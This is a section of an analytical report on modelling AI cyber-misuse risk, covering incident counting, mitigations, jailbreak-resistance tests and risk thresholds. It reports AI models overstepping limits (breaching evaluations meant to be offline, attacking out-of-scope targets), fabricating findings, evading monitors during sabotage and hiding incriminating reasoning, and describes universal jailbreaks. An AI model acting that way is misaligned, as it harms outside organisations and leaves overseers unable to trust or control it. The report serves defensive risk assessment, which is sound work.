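### Misuse steps and mistaken affordances

The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 fits existing risk models much better, because people started it. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions.

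The operators got Claude's help by claiming to be security professionals doing authorised tests, which shows that real attackers exploit the propensity listed in the extortion example. Claude also sometimes exaggerated its findings or made them up, which gives some support to the idea that unreliable AI can slow skilled attackers. The campaign doesn't give a figure for uplift, because nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the same group would have tried to enter without AI, or how many it would have entered.

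Breaches during misconfigured evaluations are better evidence about affordances. The three break-ins by Anthropic's models happened in evaluations that should have had no internet access. An analyst relying on the test design would have recorded "no internet access" and set the chance of harm to outsiders at zero. Meta and Google also disclosed breaches of outside organisations in 2026.

A risk model therefore needs an estimate of how often the real setting differs from the intended one. The invented company in the previous section had 2 million agent sessions a year, and in 20,000 of them the agent had a password it could use to do serious damage. If staff mistakenly gave the agent such a password in another 1% of sessions, the exposure and the expected number of uncorrected acts would both double.

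Anthropic found its cases because events at OpenAI prompted it to search old records. When companies search harder, the number of known breaches rises even if the underlying rate stays the same, so the cluster of disclosures doesn't show that breaches became more common in the summer of 2026.

### Counting attempts as well as incidents

A rate needs a denominator, such as the number of attempts, groups or agent sessions. Three kinds of record can help:

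| Record | What it can supply | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' threat-intelligence reports | Groups caught misusing a model, and the steps they wanted help with | Groups that escaped notice or used other models; what happened to their targets |
| Developers' usage logs | Total sessions, and the share that involve risky work | Events outside the service; use of models that people run themselves |
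| Incident databases | Public cases, with dates and types | Failed attempts, consistent damage figures, AI's contribution |

Jackson and colleagues note that the usual public lists of software vulnerabilities do not record AI's role, even when other sources confirm it. The first description of an incident can also be wrong. On 16 July, Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack and suggested it was a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. A database entry from that week would probably have recorded the attack as misuse by unknown criminals, and anyone using the database to estimate the number of attackers would have counted a group that did not exist.

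With two lists of cases, an analyst can sometimes estimate how many cases are missing from both. Suppose one developer catches 30 extortion groups, the police identify 20, and 10 groups appear on both lists. The developer has caught half of the groups known to the police. If it catches half of all groups, there are about 60 in total, although the two lists together include only 40. The estimate assumes that the lists are independent. If the developer and the police both mostly find careless groups, the lists will overlap more than independent lists would, and the true total will be above 60.

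Better denominators would require companies to share information they now keep private. The workshop's participants suggested a trusted third party modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which they said arose because companies hesitated to give data directly to regulators. They also suggested legal protection for companies that report in good faith. Such reports would be far more useful for a risk model if each gave the number of similar runs in which nothing went wrong.

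### When nothing has happened

Extortion happens often enough for analysts to estimate its rate. For an AI-caused catastrophe, they have no events to count, so they can only put an upper limit on the rate. The 3/*n* limit used earlier for test runs also works for years. If the average rate is constant and no events occur in *T* years, the upper limit is about 3/*T* a year.

Two years without a catastrophe from agents that can attack companies on their own would therefore be compatible with a rate of up to 1.5 a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the next year would be about 78%. The two-year record can't rule out a risk that high, but it doesn't show that the risk is anywhere near it. An analyst would need about 3,000 years of observation without a catastrophe to support a claim of less than one in a thousand years. These figures also assume a constant rate, which is doubtful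 because agents could do much less two years ago.

Counting precursors, events that go part of the way to a catastrophe, gives the analyst more data. If two precursors happened each year and each had a 1 in 200 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the expected rate would be 1% a year. Records might supply the number of precursors, but the chance of escalation would still come from expert judgement. Experts could base that judgement on a real case, for example by asking which of Hugging Face's defences would have stopped agents trying to do damage. Jackson and colleagues warn that few such near misses are well documented.

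### Comparing a forecast with later losses

Insurers can check a flood model against flood records. Jackson and colleagues say that AI risk modelling lacks this kind of validation, even for cyber attacks, where the data are better than for most other AI risks. They see a dilemma because validating a risk model requires comparing it with outcomes, but developers build these models to avoid the worst outcomes.

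For a frequent crime such as extortion, it is at least possible to compare a forecast with actual losses. The analyst would have to publish the forecast in advance, with a fixed period, a defined group of companies and a rule for what counts as a successful attack. SaferAI's existing estimates can't be used unchanged, because they assume that attackers have unrestricted access to a model and that defenders don't adapt. If losses were lower than estimated, either assumption could explain the difference. The analyst would first have to estimate how many criminals had access to which models, and how much companies had improved their defences.

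The records also have to be complete enough to tell the forecasts apart. The invented extortion model predicted 36 successful attacks a year with AI, compared with 12 without. If attacks are independent, chance alone would produce these yearly ranges about 95% of the time:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| All successful attacks | 25 to 48 | 6 to 19 |
| Reported attacks, if a third of victims report | 6 to 19 | 1 to 8 |

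With complete records, one year of data would usually be enough to distinguish the forecast with AI from the one without it. If only a third of victims report, a count of seven is consistent with both forecasts. A count of 12 would match the forecast with AI after allowing for missing reports, but an analyst who forgot to allow for them would conclude that AI had changed nothing. If the share of victims who report also changed during the year, perhaps because of a new law, even the trend would be unreliable.

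Financial losses are harder to compare than the number of attacks. In the example, an average attack costs $2.5 million, so one $60 million attack would cost as much as 24 average ones. Jackson and colleagues note that sources also give widely different figures for damage.

Checking each parameter separately is better than checking only the total. A forecast with twice the true number of attackers and half the true chance of success would predict the right loss, but would fail as soon as one of the two changed. Analysts can use uplift trials, whose results SaferAI's researchers hope to predict, to check some of the success probabilities before real losses occur. They can also vary each input to see which errors would change the estimate most, but a risk model whose estimate barely changes can still be wrong.

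## Linking each mitigation to a step and measuring its effect

A mitigation lowers risk only if it changes something in the chain from a risk source to harm. A developer who claims credit for a mitigation should name the parameter it changes and measure the change, although Appendix 3.3 of the Code of Practice requires only the measurement. The table gives the parameter and the measurement for the main kinds of mitigation. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and a red team is a group hired to try to defeat the model's safeguards.

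| Mitigation | What it changes | Parameter in the risk model | Test of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Capability | Chance of success at steps that need the removed knowledge | Compare models trained with and without the data, then try to restore the knowledge |
| Alignment training | Propensity | How often the model goes along with harmful requests or acts without permission | Run the same behavioural tests before and after the training |
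| Limits on tools; staged access | Affordance | Attempts per group; groups with full access; agent runs in which serious damage is possible | Repeat capability tests without the tools; check who can get access |
| Filters on requests and answers; account bans | An attacker's access to help | Share of groups that get help, and the time it costs them | Have a red team try to get past them |
| Protection of the weights | Theft | Yearly chance that attackers obtain a copy | Hire specialists to try to steal them |
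| Patching, backups and other outside defences | Context and severity | Chance of access and of movement; damage per success | Attack ranges with and without the defences; recovery drills; incident records |

Refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, belongs with alignment training because it makes the model less likely to use a harmful skill but doesn't remove the skill. Someone who steals the model could therefore retrain it to comply with those requests.

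### The extortion example with safeguards

In the extortion example, the expected loss is $24 million a year without AI and $90 million if criminal groups have unrestricted use of a capable model. Suppose the developer adds filters and account bans that prevent 48 of the 60 would-be user groups (80%) from getting help. Eight of those 48 would never have taken up extortion without AI, so they cause no losses. The other 40 carry on as in the baseline and cause $19.2 million in losses. The 12 groups that still get help cause $18 million. The total is $37.2 million, of which $13.2 million is marginal risk.

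| | Groups with AI help | Expected yearly loss | Above the $24 million baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 100% | $90 million | $66 million |
| Safeguards leave 50% unassisted | 50% | $57 million | $33 million |
| Safeguards leave 80% unassisted | 20% | $37.2 million | $13.2 million |

A developer can't treat the share of requests its filter blocks as the share of groups left unassisted, because a blocked group can try again.

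The groups that get past the safeguards are also unlikely to be of average skill. If they are the more skilled ones, and would have caused 40% of the losses without safeguards, the expected loss is $50.4 million even though the safeguards stop 80% of groups.

### From a red team's effort to an estimate of risk

Testers can measure how much effort it takes to get past a safeguard, but a risk model also needs an estimate of how many people that effort would deter. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to derive that estimate from the measured effort, using a hypothetical developer and hypothetical numbers. The developer's AI model could help a novice, someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, to cause large-scale harm through an attempt lasting more than two weeks.

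Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm. A red team then tries to get the model to answer them. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the same model without safeguards. Each tester's results give a curve showing how many requests they got the model to answer within a given time. The developer pays the testers well for success and gives them at least the resources a novice would have. It excludes people who own shares in the company, since they might prefer the safeguards to look strong.

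Account bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer measures them separately. It tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty instead. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use.

The developer then calculates the expected yearly harm:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

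Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a success. The chance that an attempt succeeds after a person has spent time *t* on it is *p*(*t*), and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to spend. Safeguards enter the calculation as a delay:

p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

Someone who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r*/*Q* days to make *r* requests. Getting past the safeguards takes another *E*(*r*) days, so the person reaches the same chance of success that much later. The uplift from the safeguarded model is its risk minus the risk with no AI model at all. (The paper's formula for the case with no AI model uses the success curve for the unsafeguarded model, which is apparently a misprint.)

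Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, each success does $50 million of damage, and a person has a 10% chance of success after getting 60 answers but no chance before then. At two requests a day, getting 60 answers takes 30 days. The safeguards add half a day per request, which doubles the time to 60 days. Without AI, the same work takes 120 days.

| | Days needed | People willing to spend that long | Successes a year | Expected yearly harm |
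|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 120 | 5% | 0.1 | $5 million |
| AI model without safeguards | 30 | 40% | 0.8 | $40 million |
| AI model with safeguards | 60 | 15% | 0.3 | $15 million |

The safeguards cut the uplift from $35 million to $10 million by exhausting people's patience, without making the task impossible for anyone. They would do much less against a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer almost any harmful request, because most of the effort goes into finding it and is not repeated for each request. If finding one took a day, the person would need 31 days instead of 60, and the expected harm would return to almost $40 million.

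Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that the number of attempts stays fixed. In the extortion example, extra groups and attempts accounted for about 45% of the increase in losses (on the logarithmic scale used earlier), and this method would miss that part entirely. The method suits a rare attack by a lone novice better than an established criminal business.

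### What tests of filters and refusals have found

Most published tests of real safeguards measure only the effort needed to bypass them. AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but that its experts needed 40 times as long to find one for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) said the time rose from about ten minutes to about seven hours.

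This is real progress, but seven hours is the time an expert needs. A novice might take weeks or never succeed, or might find a working technique online in an afternoon. If the technique is universal, seven hours adds little to an attempt that takes a month, so the formula has to count those hours once rather than for each request.

An analyst also shouldn't assume that a result for one kind of harm holds for another. According to Davies, biological misuse took about five hours of effort, while other harmful content took ten minutes. The extortion example depends on cyber safeguards, for which the evidence is less encouraging. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, and also worked when the model acted as an agent over many steps.

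More capable models aren't reliably harder to jailbreak. Across the models in Davies's comparison, capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. The differences seem to come from how much work each developer put into its safeguards, so an analyst can't assume the next model will be safer because it is more capable.

Developers' own tests tend to report the share of requests a model refused. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's system card explains that OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so the comparison probably overstates the improvement. However, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking program it had not used in training, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise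 familiar attacks.

The 91.5% is also a figure per request. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. OpenAI has a more useful test for judging repeated attempts, in which automated attackers adapt to the model's replies over several turns. The model passes at a given number of attempts only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

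These tests cover the model alone, without the public product's filters. They therefore understate the product's protections, and an analyst still needs a test of the whole product.

### Removing knowledge before training

Developers can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers trained the models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. They flagged documents using a list of key terms, and in one version a second program checked some of the flagged documents. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering in two stages took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

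The researchers then asked the models biology questions that can stand in for dangerous knowledge. A model could score 46% on the usual multiple-choice version by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a second version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

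This is good evidence of a change in capability because the models differed only in their training data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller effect at Anthropic, where filtering out information on weapons reduced the margin above chance on a test of harmful capabilities by a third. On a test with four choices, where chance is 25%, this would mean a fall in accuracy from, for example, 55% to 45%.

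Filtering is especially relevant to open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models still resisted retraining after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that filtering had removed.

Ten thousand steps is limited protection. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard in such a model would cost less than $100 in computing, assuming the attacker already has suitable training data and knows how to use it. O'Brien and colleagues think the data could be the harder part. They note that the harmless research dataset they used, together with its test questions, cost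 over $200,000 to make.

Maiwald and colleagues removed that obstacle by testing protein language models with public data. These models learn from protein sequences instead of text, and biologists use them to predict, for example, what a mutation will do. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without proteins from viruses. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

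The effect on individual virus families varied widely around the average. One family accounted for more than three quarters of the largest model's lost performance on the basic language task, while mutation prediction hardly changed for some other families. Retraining on the removed sequences restored the lost performance at every model size. The cost of retraining rose with model size but was only $47–79 for the largest model.

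Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that retraining can sometimes quickly give biological models the knowledge that was filtered out of their training data. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that when the data are public and the model is open, filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them. An analyst should therefore assume that filtering lowers the chance of success for people who use the AI model as released. For people who can retrain it, the analyst should add a modest delay and cost, unless the removed data are hard to find.

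Filtering also can't stop a model from using dangerous material that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions well when given a passage containing the answer. This limitation matters less if a person with the passage could have read it without the model's help.

Filtering training data would probably do little to reduce extortion. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. The skills an extortionist wants from a model, such as finding flaws in code and writing persuasive messages, come from a great deal of ordinary text.

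### Alignment training, monitoring and access

A mitigation that targets propensity should lower the rate at which a model does things nobody authorised. OpenAI built a test that used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that preceded the attack on Hugging Face and included tempting targets in the surrounding systems. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of its coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra got about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

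These figures compare two models that differ in more than their alignment training. To measure the effect of the training alone, a developer would have to test the same model just before and just after it. One reduction is also much larger than the other, and in AISI's simulations, described earlier, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets more often than Sol. An analyst who needed one number for ordinary coding work would do better to start from the halving than from the drop to zero.

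An improvement in one layer can come with a loss in another. OpenAI says that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol could and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors while carrying out sabotage, the model sometimes succeeded. The invented company from the discussion of loss of control expected four uncorrected acts of tampering a year, with monitors and reviewers missing 2% of acts. Halving the rate of tampering would reduce the expected number to two, but if the monitors and reviewers then missed 4% of acts, it would return to four.

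A safeguard also works only when it is switched on. The Hugging Face attack began in an evaluation with the cyber filters off. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the attack. A risk model should therefore include the share of runs that each safeguard covers and treat the uncovered runs separately.

Limits on access reduce the number of people who can use a capability. For Astra, OpenAI planned to give advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders. If the checks on applicants work, most of the 60 extortion groups never get the full model. The developer can test the checks by submitting applications with false credentials and counting how many pass.

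### Why layers can't simply be multiplied

Developers describe their safeguards as layers, but multiplying the layers' failure rates gives the combined rate only if the failures are independent. Suppose refusal training, a filter on requests and a filter on answers each fail against 10% of attacks. With independent failures, all three fail against 0.1% of attacks. If the same attacks defeat all three, the second and third layers add no protection and the combined failure rate is still 10%.

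In the extortion example, the marginal risk would be $66,000 a year if 0.1% of groups got help and $6.6 million if 10% did. The tests of the separate layers would give the same results in both cases.

Real layers usually fall somewhere between the two, and even a little dependence makes it much more likely that all of them fail together. Suppose 5% of attacks use an unusually good technique that beats each layer 90% of the time. For each layer to fail 10% of the time overall, the other attacks must beat it about 5.8% of the time. All three layers then fail together in 3.7% of attacks, 37 times the figure for independent layers. Almost all of these failures come from that technique.

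Filters and refusals are likely to share weaknesses because both depend on interpreting the meaning of text. A harmful request that the model doesn't refuse may also get past the filter, particularly if the developer built both from similar models and examples. Identity checks use different evidence, and a victim's offline backups don't depend on the AI company at all, so these measures should be less likely to fail when a filter does.

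O'Brien and colleagues found that complementary layers of defence can still fail together. They combined data filtering with circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts the model's processing of harmful material. Circuit breaking made it much harder for a model to use dangerous passages supplied to it, which filtering alone couldn't prevent, while filtering withstood retraining much better than circuit breaking did. But none of the defences they tested, alone or combined, withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied it with dangerous passages. A developer who had tested each layer only against the attack it was designed for would have missed this weakness.

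The remedy is to measure each layer on the attacks that got past the earlier ones. If the request filter fails against 10% of attacks, refusals fail against 60% of those, and the answer filter fails against 80% of the attacks that get past both, then 4.8% of attacks get past all three layers (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8). To collect these figures, testers need to be able to switch layers on and off. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and disabled selected mitigations so that AISI could probe parts of the system separately.

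The same caution applies to a safety case. Murray and colleagues note that people who try to calculate overall confidence often assume that the arguments are independent. Three arguments that depend on the same red team being competent would all fail if it wasn't.

### When blocked users go to another model

The estimate of $37.2 million assumes that a group blocked by this model gets no help from AI. If half of the blocked groups instead get equal help from another model, 60% of the would-be users have help, 20% from this model and 40% from the other, and the expected loss is $63.6 million.

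Several accurate statements about the same situation can sound contradictory:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much do groups using this model add to the baseline? | $13.2 million |
| How much do groups using either model add? | $39.6 million |
| How much would the loss fall if this model disappeared? | $6.6 million |
| How much do this model's safeguards save? | $26.4 million |

The third answer is half of the first because half of this model's users would get the same help elsewhere if the model disappeared. The last answer is half of the $52.8 million that the safeguards would save if blocked groups could not get the same help elsewhere.

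The risk from this model, meaning harm done with its help, is $13.2 million. The total risk to society is $63.6 million, and the developer's safeguards can't reduce it below $57 million while the other model stays available on the same terms. A government deciding whether to pay for better hospital security needs the total for society. A developer comparing two filters needs to know how much each would reduce the loss after allowing for people who switch to the other model. If the developer reports only the $13.2 million, readers may think its safeguards have solved most of the problem.

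How many people would switch depends on what else is available. For cyber attacks, AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models had four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Davies says open-weight models are also 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. The assumption of equal help is therefore too pessimistic just after a major release and becomes more realistic within months.

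Specialised biological tools offer another route. Epoch AI found that 95% of leading language models had some kind of safeguard, compared with 1.4% of other biological AI models. Keeping a specialised tool private may not be enough either. *ReproBAIT* (2026) tested whether coding agents could rebuild three biological tools from limited descriptions, given training resources and a fixed budget of time and computing power. The agents came close to the released version of one tool and matched or exceeded the published results of another on a measure of chemical validity. No attempt clearly succeeded with the third. An analyst should consider whether an agent could write a replacement from a published paper before giving a developer full credit for withholding its code.

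### Decay, theft and open release

If the safeguards weaken as people share ways to bypass them, and the proportion of unassisted groups falls steadily from 80% to 50% over the first year, the average is 65% and the expected loss for the year is $47.1 million. A developer who tested only in the week of release would report an expected loss almost $10 million lower.

Automation speeds up jailbreaking. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. If a program can do much of the work, the hours an expert needs to break a filter may be a poor guide to how much protection the filter gives.

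Clymer and colleagues propose that the red team keep working for as long as the model is on the market. Testers would watch for techniques circulating online and have money to buy them, since a novice might do the same. If the risk estimate seems likely to exceed the limit, the developer would have a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

They checked whether a month was short enough by simulating a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example values, the risk took three months to go over the limit, because a novice needs time to complete an attempt. A group that already knows how to extort companies could use a jailbreak in its next attack, so the developer would have to respond much faster.

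Theft bypasses filters, account bans and monitoring, since none of them is part of the weights. A stolen copy retains its refusal training, but a thief can usually undo it cheaply. If there is a 5% chance each year that someone steals the weights, and every group then has unrestricted use of the model, the expected loss in the first year rises from $37.2 million to $39.8 million. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, so the chance that criminals have one grows to about 14% by the third year, and the expected loss reaches $44.7 million. The assumption that every group gains access is pessimistic, because a state that stole the model might well keep it to itself.

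With an open release, the chance that attackers have a copy is 100% from the first day. The developer can still filter the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and try to make both measures hard to undo. It can also delay the release until companies are better defended. But it can't patch copies already downloaded, so its estimate should use the protection that remains after a determined user has retrained the model.

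Another company's open release also limits how long a closed model's safeguards help. Suppose an equally capable open model appears after five months and half of the blocked groups switch to it. The expected loss is then an annual rate of $37.2 million for five months and $63.6 million for the other seven, for a total of $52.6 million over the year.

### Defences outside the developer's control

Better defences at the target work against every attacker, whichever model they use. In the extortion example, suppose that separating company networks cuts every group's chance of moving through them by 40%. Every expected loss then also falls by 40%, from $24 million to $14.4 million in the baseline and from $63.6 million to $38.2 million in the case with substitution. With safeguards that leave 80% unassisted and no substitution, the loss would be $22.3 million, less than it was before AI.

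Clymer and colleagues represent such measures in their formula as a lower chance of success or less damage from each success, and leave the effort of getting past the model's safeguards unchanged. This separation prevents a developer from counting the same improvement twice, for example by lowering the chance of success after a test on a well-defended network and then lowering it again because the network is well defended.

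A developer can help organisations strengthen their defences by giving defenders early access to a capable model so they can find and fix flaws. But the developer doesn't control how quickly organisations act, so to include the improvement in its estimate, it needs evidence from them, such as how many have installed a patch or restored their systems from a backup in a drill. A list of flaws its model found is not enough, because a hospital that hasn't installed the patch is as exposed as before.

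## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Suppose the developer in the extortion example has put its model in a high cyber tier, because the model can take over a weakly defended network by itself. The developer adds filters and account bans, and the expected loss falls from $90 million a year to $37.2 million. The model stays in the same tier. Developers mostly define tiers by what a model can do, and filters and bans leave its abilities unchanged. (Filtering the training data is an exception, since it can remove a capability.)

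Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that AI developers usually use capability thresholds to decide what risk to accept. They point out that safeguards become harder to justify and calibrate when a threshold isn't directly linked to a harm. A developer therefore needs another step to get from a capability tier to a decision. It can set required safeguards for each tier, set a limit on estimated harm, or write a safety case.

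### Attaching safeguards to a tier

The November version of METR's template uses the first approach. Its lower cyber tier starts at the eight-hour hacking challenges described earlier. Before developing a model in this tier, the company needs security that would stop most attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the company needs identity checks for customers who want advanced cyber abilities, monitoring for misuse, and "best-effort" refusal training and filters. The next tier starts at challenges that take 40 hours. It requires usage limits that would prevent a sustained campaign and security against sophisticated state attackers.

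This approach is easy to follow because the company knows before training what it will have to build, and an outsider can check whether the safeguards exist. But a requirement for "best-effort" filters barely specifies how well they must work. In the extortion example, safeguards that stop 50% of groups and safeguards that stop 95% could both satisfy METR's lower cyber tier, though the marginal loss would be $33 million a year with the first and $3.3 million with the second.

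METR's biological tier does require the company to verify that thousands of hours of red-teaming cannot find a universal jailbreak. This is demanding, given that AISI had found such a jailbreak in every system it had tested by December 2025. METR also warns that the safeguards in its template may not be enough for their tiers.

Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, propose defining the tiers by expected harm instead. Their memo came out of a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. Under their scheme, some safeguards are compulsory for every system in a tier, and others can move a system to a lower tier. A model can also move up a tier without changing, for example because someone publishes a new jailbreak or a skilled criminal group becomes active. The developer then has to add safeguards until the model returns to the lower tier.

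Caputo and colleagues accept that nobody can estimate every harm well enough for this. Where numerical estimates are impossible, they would use scenarios, making the full scenario the top tier and partial versions of it the lower tiers. They would use capability tiers only if scenarios fail too. They consider cyber attacks a good candidate for numerical estimates, partly because minor harms will probably appear before major ones and existing reporting systems will pick up many of them. That may be optimistic, given the gaps in incident records described earlier.

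### The extortion example against a limit

Suppose a regulator sets a limit of $20 million a year on the marginal loss from extortion. (The figure is invented.) Unrestricted use of the model adds $66 million to the baseline, and the safeguards reduce this in proportion to the share of groups they stop:

marginal loss = $66 million × (1 − share of groups stopped)

To keep the marginal loss within the limit, the safeguards must stop at least 69.7% of the groups. Safeguards that stop 80% meet this requirement and leave a marginal loss of $13.2 million.

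The developer can choose how to meet a limit like this. Suppose its current safeguards stop only 60% of groups, which leaves $26.4 million. Better monitoring would raise the share to 75% for $3 million a year, and stricter identity checks would raise it to 71% for $1 million. Both would meet the limit, and the developer will be tempted by the cheaper identity checks, although they leave almost no room for error.

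Caputo and colleagues call this a risk budget and contrast it with having a regulator mandate particular safeguards whatever they cost. Under a budget, companies benefit from finding cheaper or more effective safeguards. Mandates may work better while the science of mitigation is immature, or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against risk. A mixture seems sensible. Protecting model weights is a good candidate for a mandate because nobody can recall a stolen copy, whereas a developer can replace a weak filter within weeks.

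### Why a measured 80% may not be enough

The 80% is a test result, and the true share could be lower. Suppose a red team plays the criminal groups. The table gives the lowest true share compatible with each result at 95% confidence.

| Simulated groups stopped | Lowest compatible share | Marginal loss at that share |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 60% | $26 million |
| 40 of 50 | 68% | $21 million |
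| 160 of 200 | 75% | $17 million |

The safeguards stopped 80% of groups in all three tests, but only the largest test shows, at this confidence level, that the loss is below $20 million.

A larger test deals with bad luck in the sample. It doesn't help if the red team is less skilled than real criminals, or if conditions change after the test. Ziosi and colleagues mention a technique called robust decision making, which climate and disaster planners use to test an option against many plausible futures. A simple version for the extortion example changes one assumption at a time and keeps the measured 80%:

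| Changed assumption | Marginal loss | Within $20 million? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $13.2 million | Yes |
| Safeguards weaken steadily to 50% over the year | $23.1 million | No |
| The groups that get through are more skilled than average | $26.4 million | No |
| 5% yearly chance that someone steals the weights, first year | $15.8 million | Yes |
| The same chance of theft, third year | $20.7 million | No |
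| Unrestricted use would add $132 million, not $66 million | $26.4 million | No |

The developer's safety margin for such errors and changes is $6.8 million, so the true loss could be about 50% higher than the estimate without passing the limit. Each of four of the five changes exceeds this margin.

The last row may be the most serious, because estimates of what a model adds are very uncertain. SaferAI's human and simulated experts, for example, differed tenfold. If the true increase in the extortion example were $660 million, the safeguards would have to stop 97% of groups. Red-teaming would not reveal this error, however much was done, because the error is in a different part of the risk model.

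Caputo and colleagues would make the safety margin larger where measurement is poorer and in higher tiers, where a mistake does more damage. They would also require stronger evidence from anyone who wants to reduce it. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave out safety margins, although the EU Code calls for them.

A developer should also state its safety margin. If four teams each estimate one factor and quietly add 50% to be safe, the product is about five times too high, and decision-makers can't tell how much of it is caution. Central estimates with one stated margin are easier to check.

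### Limits on an average and limits on a chance

A model can meet a limit on expected loss and still have a sizeable chance of exceeding that limit. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the safeguards stop 87.5% of groups and a 20% chance that they stop only 50%, perhaps because a jailbreak might spread. They stop 80% on average, so the expected marginal loss is again $13.2 million, but there is a 20% chance that the loss will be $33 million. This model would fail a rule that allowed at most a 5% chance of a loss above $20 million, but it would pass a rule that limited only the expected loss.

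For catastrophes, a limit on the chance makes more sense because average harm means little for an event that may happen once or never. METR's template cites one example: no more than a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If the chance stayed at 10% and the years were independent, the chance of at least one such event in ten years would be 65%. If the limit applied to each company separately and six companies each reached it, the chance in a single year would be 47%, assuming their risks were independent.

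Anyone who sets a limit has to say whether it covers one model, one company or the whole industry, and over what period. Caputo and colleagues note that discussion tends to focus on each company's own process, although society accepts the risk from all companies together.

### Working back from harm to a capability threshold

Estimating harm takes months, while a developer can run a capability test in days. In a 2024 paper on risk thresholds that both Ziosi and Caputo draw on, Koessler and colleagues suggest that developers use a limit on harm to help set capability thresholds, then use those thresholds for day-to-day decisions.

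To see how this could work in the extortion example, suppose experts have estimated the marginal loss for three levels of capability, the highest of which is the current model's.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | $6 million | $26 million | $66 million |
| Safeguards stop 60% of groups | $2.4 million | $10.4 million | $26.4 million |
| Safeguards stop 80% of groups | $1.2 million | $5.2 million | $13.2 million |

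With a limit of $20 million, a developer could release a level 1 model without safeguards. A level 2 model would need safeguards that stop at least 23% of groups, and a level 3 model would need the 70% calculated earlier. Like METR's template, this approach attaches safeguards to tiers, but it also gives each requirement a reason and a number that testers can check.

The thresholds stay correct only while the rest of the world stays the same. If the number of criminal groups doubled, every figure in the table would double. A level 2 model with safeguards that stop 60% of groups would then cause a marginal loss of $20.8 million and fail, even though neither the model nor its safeguards had changed. The developer would have to recalculate the thresholds whenever attackers, defences or rival models changed much, because a model's capability alone doesn't determine its risk.

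### Which risk models can support a limit

The two leading types of risk model, scenario-based estimation and Bayesian networks for setting thresholds, suit different decisions. Jackson and colleagues point out that deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold requires a risk model that clearly describes what happens near that threshold. For choosing a safeguard, the risk model needs to represent the steps of the attack accurately.

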